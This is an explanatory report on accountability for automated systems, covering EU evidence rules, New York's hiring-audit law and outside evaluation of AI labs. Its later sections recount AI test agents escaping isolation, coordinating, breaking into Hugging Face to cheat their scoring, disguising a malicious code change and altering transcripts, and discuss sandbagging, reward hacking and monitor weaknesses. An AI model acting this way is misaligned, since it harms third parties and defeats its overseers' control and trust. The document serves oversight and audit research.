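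A different approach is to rule against owners who withhold evidence about their systems. In the 1980s the Danish manufacturer Danfoss paid some employees individual supplements without explaining how it set them. Women earned about 7% less than men on average, but no woman could show why her own pay was lower. The EU's court ruled in 1989 that when a pay system is this opaque and women earn less on average, the employer must prove that it does not discriminate.

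The court was more cautious in the 2012 case of Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview. It ruled that she had no right to information about the successful candidate, but that a court could consider the company's refusal to disclose anything when deciding whether to presume discrimination. Someone rejected by a secret hiring program could use the same argument, though one refusal to answer would probably not be enough.

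The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, contains a stronger version of this rule for dangerous products. It covers software, including AI. Suppose a pump controlled by AI gives a diabetic woman too much insulin and she ends up in hospital. Her case might proceed as follows:

1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as her medical records.
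2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, such as the pump's logs, and protects any trade secrets in it.
3. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the pump was defective.
4. The court also presumes that the defect caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect.
5. The manufacturer can still win by proving that either presumption is wrong.

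Even when a manufacturer discloses everything, the system may be too complex for the injured person to prove a defect. The court must then presume a defect if she shows that one is likely. This is almost the opposite of the English presumption in the Horizon cases that computers work properly. The rule on disclosure would have made it risky for Tesla to deny having its crash data.

That rule has a gap. A manufacturer has to hand over only evidence at its disposal, so one that never recorded the doses has nothing to withhold. The drafters partly anticipated this by also requiring courts to presume a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, including a rule that requires it to keep logs. But the AI Act's logging rule won't apply to medical devices until August 2028, so until then the injured woman would need another law that required the pump to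 record its doses.

The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm, mainly injury, damage to property and loss of data. People who have wrongly lost a job, a loan or a benefit cannot use it. The Commission proposed a second directive with similar evidence rules for a wider range of claims against users and makers of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### How New York's audit law failed

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. The auditor must be independent, and employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

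In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that 155 student investigators had searched the websites of 391 employers for this information and found audit results from 18, or about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The 373 employers without posted audit results did not necessarily break the law. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer that publishes nothing has no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law. The researchers call this "null compliance".

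In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was enforcing the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.

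The fines themselves are not trivial. Each day of illegal use is a separate violation, and the maximum is $500 for the first and $1,500 for each later one. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe up to

$500 + 364 × $1,500 = $546,500

But employers had little reason to fear such a fine. Relying on complaints also works poorly here, because a rejected candidate may not know that software was involved, and an employer that illegally skips the audit may well not disclose the tool either. The city could instead require every large employer to state whether it uses such tools and, if it considers them exempt, to explain why. It could then check a random sample of the answers.

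Even an employer that complied fully could publish a result showing severe bias and keep using the tool, because the law requires the auditor to calculate how often the tool favours each group but sets no limit on the difference. The employer would still risk a lawsuit under older anti-discrimination laws.

### What governments lose

New York's experience shows how opacity can make a law hard to enforce. Laws against discrimination apply to software as much as to managers, but officials have to compare how a system treats different people before they can find a violation. If they lack the records to do this, they can't tell a discriminatory employer from a fair one.

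Victims have the same difficulty with proof, and must usually pay to overcome it. The Idaho lawsuit took four years to reach Winmill's ruling, which awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $400,234 in fees for part of their work so far. Few people whose budgets fall by a few thousand dollars could risk that much. The Idaho plaintiffs could sue as a group because the state had cut many people's budgets under the same formula, but someone refused a flat or a job may never find others refused by the same system.

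An audit can also make things worse if officials and the public trust a certificate that rests on little evidence. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone for years while the German firm TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. The inspectors announced their visits, which let PIP hide the illegal silicone beforehand. In 2017 the EU's court ruled that such certifiers had no general duty to inspect without warning or to examine the products, though they had to act on signs of trouble.

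The AI Act follows the same general model of certifying products. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider will assess its own system, without an outside certifier. An authority can later ask for the evidence, but people who see the official mark on a hiring program may assume that someone independent has already examined it.

Ragnedda and Ruiu describe a subtler problem they call "bias laundering". An institution makes a political choice, such as what a welfare model should predict, and turns it into a technical target. An auditor then confirms that the model meets the target, which makes the original choice look objective. They want audits to record who chose the goal and which alternatives the institution considered. They also want public contracts to guarantee access to change logs, incident reports and independent tests. Both demands seem reasonable, and the second would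 have helped Houston, which could not check the scores it was paying for.

### The cost of strict duties

The strongest objection to strict duties is that they cost too much for small firms and public bodies. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that meeting the AI Act's requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, plus up to €7,500 to verify it. A provider could probably afford that, but a study for the Commission estimated that setting up a quality management system, which the Act also requires, might cost a firm without one €193,000 to €330,000. A company with five customers might leave the market because it can't spread that cost as widely as one with 1,000. Strict rules could therefore leave public bodies with fewer suppliers, and perhaps more dependent on the large ones.

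A small council faces a similar problem when it buys software. It may have no one who can judge an audit, and paying for one might take money from the services it provides. If it does without software, its staff will make the decisions, and their reasons may be no easier to check.

Some of these costs can be shared. If 50 councils use the same product and a thorough audit costs €100,000, each council's share is €2,000. The audit would not show how the product performs on each council's own residents, so each would still need to check a sample of local decisions. The supplier could be required to provide the records needed for these checks as a condition of sale.

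Governments also end up paying for weak records. Idaho saved money when it abolished human reviews and stopped testing its formula, but then had to pay for years of litigation and a replacement system. Winmill ordered the state to write down the standard it applied to appeals, which it had never done. He expected this to cost something, but also to recover much of the expense by making hearings quicker and more accurate.

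The objection is stronger against duties that require new staff and procedures than against basic records, which cost very little to store. The EU postponed both the duty to log decisions and the duty to set up quality management systems, when it could have kept the first on schedule and given small firms more time for the second.

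## What can outside auditors see at the leading AI companies?

Good records don't help outsiders much if they have no right to read them. In July 2026, OpenAI had detailed logs of how AI agents it was testing had broken into another company's systems. It chose to let three outside investigators study many of the logs, on terms it had agreed with them in advance.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, some reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack.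 Many had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to cheat the scoring.

Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI had received warnings much earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and saw agents accessing the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software server. OpenAI made repairs and restarted the tests two days later. The incident managers did not yet understand that the agents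 were communicating, or why that mattered. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to act sooner.

### Why tests of a finished model miss such risks

Outside evaluators usually test a model shortly before its release by sending it questions over the internet. On 26 June METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models later involved in the attack. OpenAI had given METR the final model, a version without safeguards, and the model's unedited written reasoning (METR, 2026). This was generous by the industry's standards, though OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. OpenAI says agents inside the company first took control of the software server on the day METR published its tests. METR could not have discovered this from GPT-5.6 Sol's answers.

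About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the other model, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a test of models awaiting release would not have included it. The agents behaved as they did partly because they shared a server, some could run for days, and many had impossible tasks. The damage they did also depended on OpenAI's alarms and the staff who answered them. An auditor with the full weights of both models could not have learned from those weights that someone would see an alert and let the test continue.

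AI companies increasingly use their strongest models for their own research, and the risk depends on what those models are allowed to do and who is watching them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, therefore proposes that independent evaluators work inside the companies with access close to an employee's. People now call them embedded evaluators.

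Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In March, one METR employee also spent just three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors its internal agents, and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about.

Tests before release also have gaps. The UK's AI Security Institute could not check whether the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own tests showed that it had fixed the problem, and the public had to rely on that claim.

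### What the investigators could and could not check

After the break-in, OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to its offices. They planned to stay two days but returned twice, spending six days there in all. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the terms they worked under.

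They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. METR had published close versions of six of them the day before the agreement, in a proposal for investigating such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of the exercises had contributed to the bad behaviour.

The list left out much of what an auditor would want to know about the company. The investigators were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans for preventing a repeat. They also did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, or what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Their report is therefore good evidence about the agents, but the public has only OpenAI's account of whether the company handled the warnings competently.

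The investigators could not query the prototype behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had shut the model down and encrypted it, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That is a sensible way to treat a dangerous model, but it prevented the investigators from rerunning a case under slightly different conditions to see how the model would respond. They also had no direct access to the company's systems and had to request data, which OpenAI often supplied. They spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth.

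OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out that this sample was incomplete, OpenAI supplied another 1,196, some of which overlapped with the first batch. To test whether anything important was still missing, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their files had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a strong check because it compares two separate records, and OpenAI would have had to falsify both consistently to defeat it.

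OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The private version of the report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the prototype was trained and used. METR stated that, apart from the removals disclosed in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers can't verify that statement, but it gives them more information than unexplained redactions would.

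METR also disclosed that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It wrote that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An inspector with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

### When there is too much evidence

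The Post Office's victims spent years trying to obtain one error log, whereas METR's investigators had too much to read. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 65 years to read them all.

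The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. OpenAI raised the agents' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens of text a minute. METR takes no payment from companies for such work, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Few universities or newsrooms could have paid that much.

The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself hard to check. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they read about. One agent disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description, and the AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader suggested the concern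 was overstated, partly because other agents had approved the change.

The AI readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule out that it had. Using another company's model would have been safer, but it would have required OpenAI to let a competitor's system process its confidential files. The evidence was also slightly contaminated, because the attacking agents had altered parts of at least 96 transcripts. Those alterations looked like small, obvious experiments, but subtler changes may have gone unnoticed.

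Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested AI readers on transcripts that people had already checked for misconduct. With the readers set to raise false alarms on 5% of innocent transcripts, the best caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly to hide what it can do. Catching more meant accepting more false alarms. (Two of Anthropic's newer models refused to do the work at all.)

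Hall and Thompson conclude that AI readers are useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but not for finding nearly every case. The arithmetic supports them. If an auditor knows a reader's error rates,

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

A reader that catches 80% of transcripts containing sandbagging and wrongly flags 5% of the others might flag 8% of a company's transcripts. The estimated share containing sandbagging is then (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 4%. But if only 100 transcripts in 100,000 contain sandbagging, the same reader will catch 80 of them, along with about 5,000 false alarms, and miss the other 20. The estimate also fails for anything this rare, because a small error in the false alarm rate would be larger than the share being estimated. And the error rates come from transcripts that people have already labelled,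 which may not resemble the next incident.

People still have to read some of the original transcripts. An auditor could have several people check a random sample without seeing the AI's summaries, then compare the results. METR's team checked some of the AI's work by hand, but had little time for this in six days.

### Why nobody had to report it

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. Goyal and colleagues note that the break-in did not have to be reported under this law, because it defines such incidents narrowly.

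Most of the definition concerns death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened, and the break-in caused none of these. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. A lawyer could argue that the exception for tests should not apply because ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not deception. The state would still have to show the increased risk of catastrophe.

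OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway, but it could decide what to reveal and when. The public learned in August about warnings that went back to May. A simpler rule requiring developers to report whenever their agents entered someone else's computers without permission would have covered the break-in whether or not anyone was hurt.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. Its final version follows California's law closely, so it may not cover a similar incident either. Illinois's SB 315 goes further in one respect, by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. However, the company chooses and pays the auditor, who checks whether it meets the law's own requirements, which include publishing a safety framework.

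Federal oversight depends largely on companies' cooperation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, works with developers under agreements and has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. In August the White House said it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. It would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

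### The September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

None of this specified what the evaluators would be able to do. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter sets five conditions. Evaluators should be independent of the company, and the company should admit several groups with different expertise. Evaluators should be free to publish their methods, findings and terms, and be protected from retaliation. They should also have the same access as senior employees who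 do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

Charnock and colleagues' paper, which GovAI published three days later, makes more detailed recommendations. Evaluators should be present continuously, because a company can change its models and monitoring within weeks. They should publish a detailed report at least every three months. At a minimum, they should examine how the company monitors its internal agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models are trying to deceive it. A company that refuses a request for information should tell the evaluator why. Serious problems that managers leave unresolved should go to the board and, eventually, to a government body.

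Companies reasonably object that an evaluator who walks around the office may see secrets unrelated to the audit, and that a published finding could be used in a lawsuit. The paper suggests background checks, separate work areas and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. It also points out that inspectors already work on site at banks and meat processors. In those industries, though, the law gives inspectors the right to be there.

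OpenAI published its own principles for assessors on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include time for a company to fix problems before anyone publishes them. The delay is reasonable for security flaws that criminals could exploit, provided it has a fixed end.

### OpenAI's first agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations with quite different assignments: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

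Apollo Research has the largest team among the groups that have given details. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.

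Transluce has published the terms of its access in unusual detail. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that this access is not comparable to an employee's. The table compares these terms with the conditions in the open letter.

| The open letter asks for | Transluce's terms |
|---|---|
| Independence from the company | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and office space, and must approve the staff |
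| Access equal to that of senior staff | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Freedom to publish, with narrow redactions | Editorial control, but OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| Direct contact with the board | Yes, with the board's safety committee, which also receives the unredacted report |
| Protection from retaliation | Not among the terms Transluce lists |

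The most serious restriction is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal-only. If Transluce found the same tendencies in the prototype's successor, it could tell the board's committee but not the public. Transluce can still report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.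 Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, although it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of groups and notes that nobody forced the company to admit them, but agrees that the terms do not fulfil Altman's pledge. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, describes their access to its most sensitive tools and models as "deep".

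Both descriptions can be accurate. Reading the records of OpenAI's largest training run gives far deeper access than sending questions to a finished model, but an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues would not have an ordinary employee's access. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion.

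### Three dismissals

Conversations between staff and evaluators were already a sensitive subject at OpenAI. On 9 October the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

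The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

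Outsiders cannot judge who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company may legitimately dismiss someone who leaks secrets, even to a trusted evaluator. But whatever their reason, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious, and evaluators rely on employees to point out what they miss. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to investigate, but it does not cover reports to a private group such as METR. Written rules about what staff may tell an embedded evaluator, agreed before the work begins, would protect both the company's secrets and its employees.

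### Who can end the arrangement

OpenAI selected the four organisations, approves Transluce's staff and decides on its requests for more access. It can also let the pilots expire. The evaluators can withdraw and explain why, which might embarrass OpenAI but would leave them with no access. Anthropic's pledge is for a continuing arrangement, but Amodei describes it as unilateral, so Anthropic could also withdraw it.

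Competition makes companies less likely to keep such promises. A company that lets evaluators in risks a damaging report, while a rival that keeps them out risks only criticism for its secrecy. A law that gave inspectors the same access at every large developer would remove that disadvantage. The yearly audits in Illinois are a step in this direction, but they don't give inspectors the right to enter a company and choose what to examine.

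Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. They have not settled the details, and Transluce cannot begin without OpenAI's consent.
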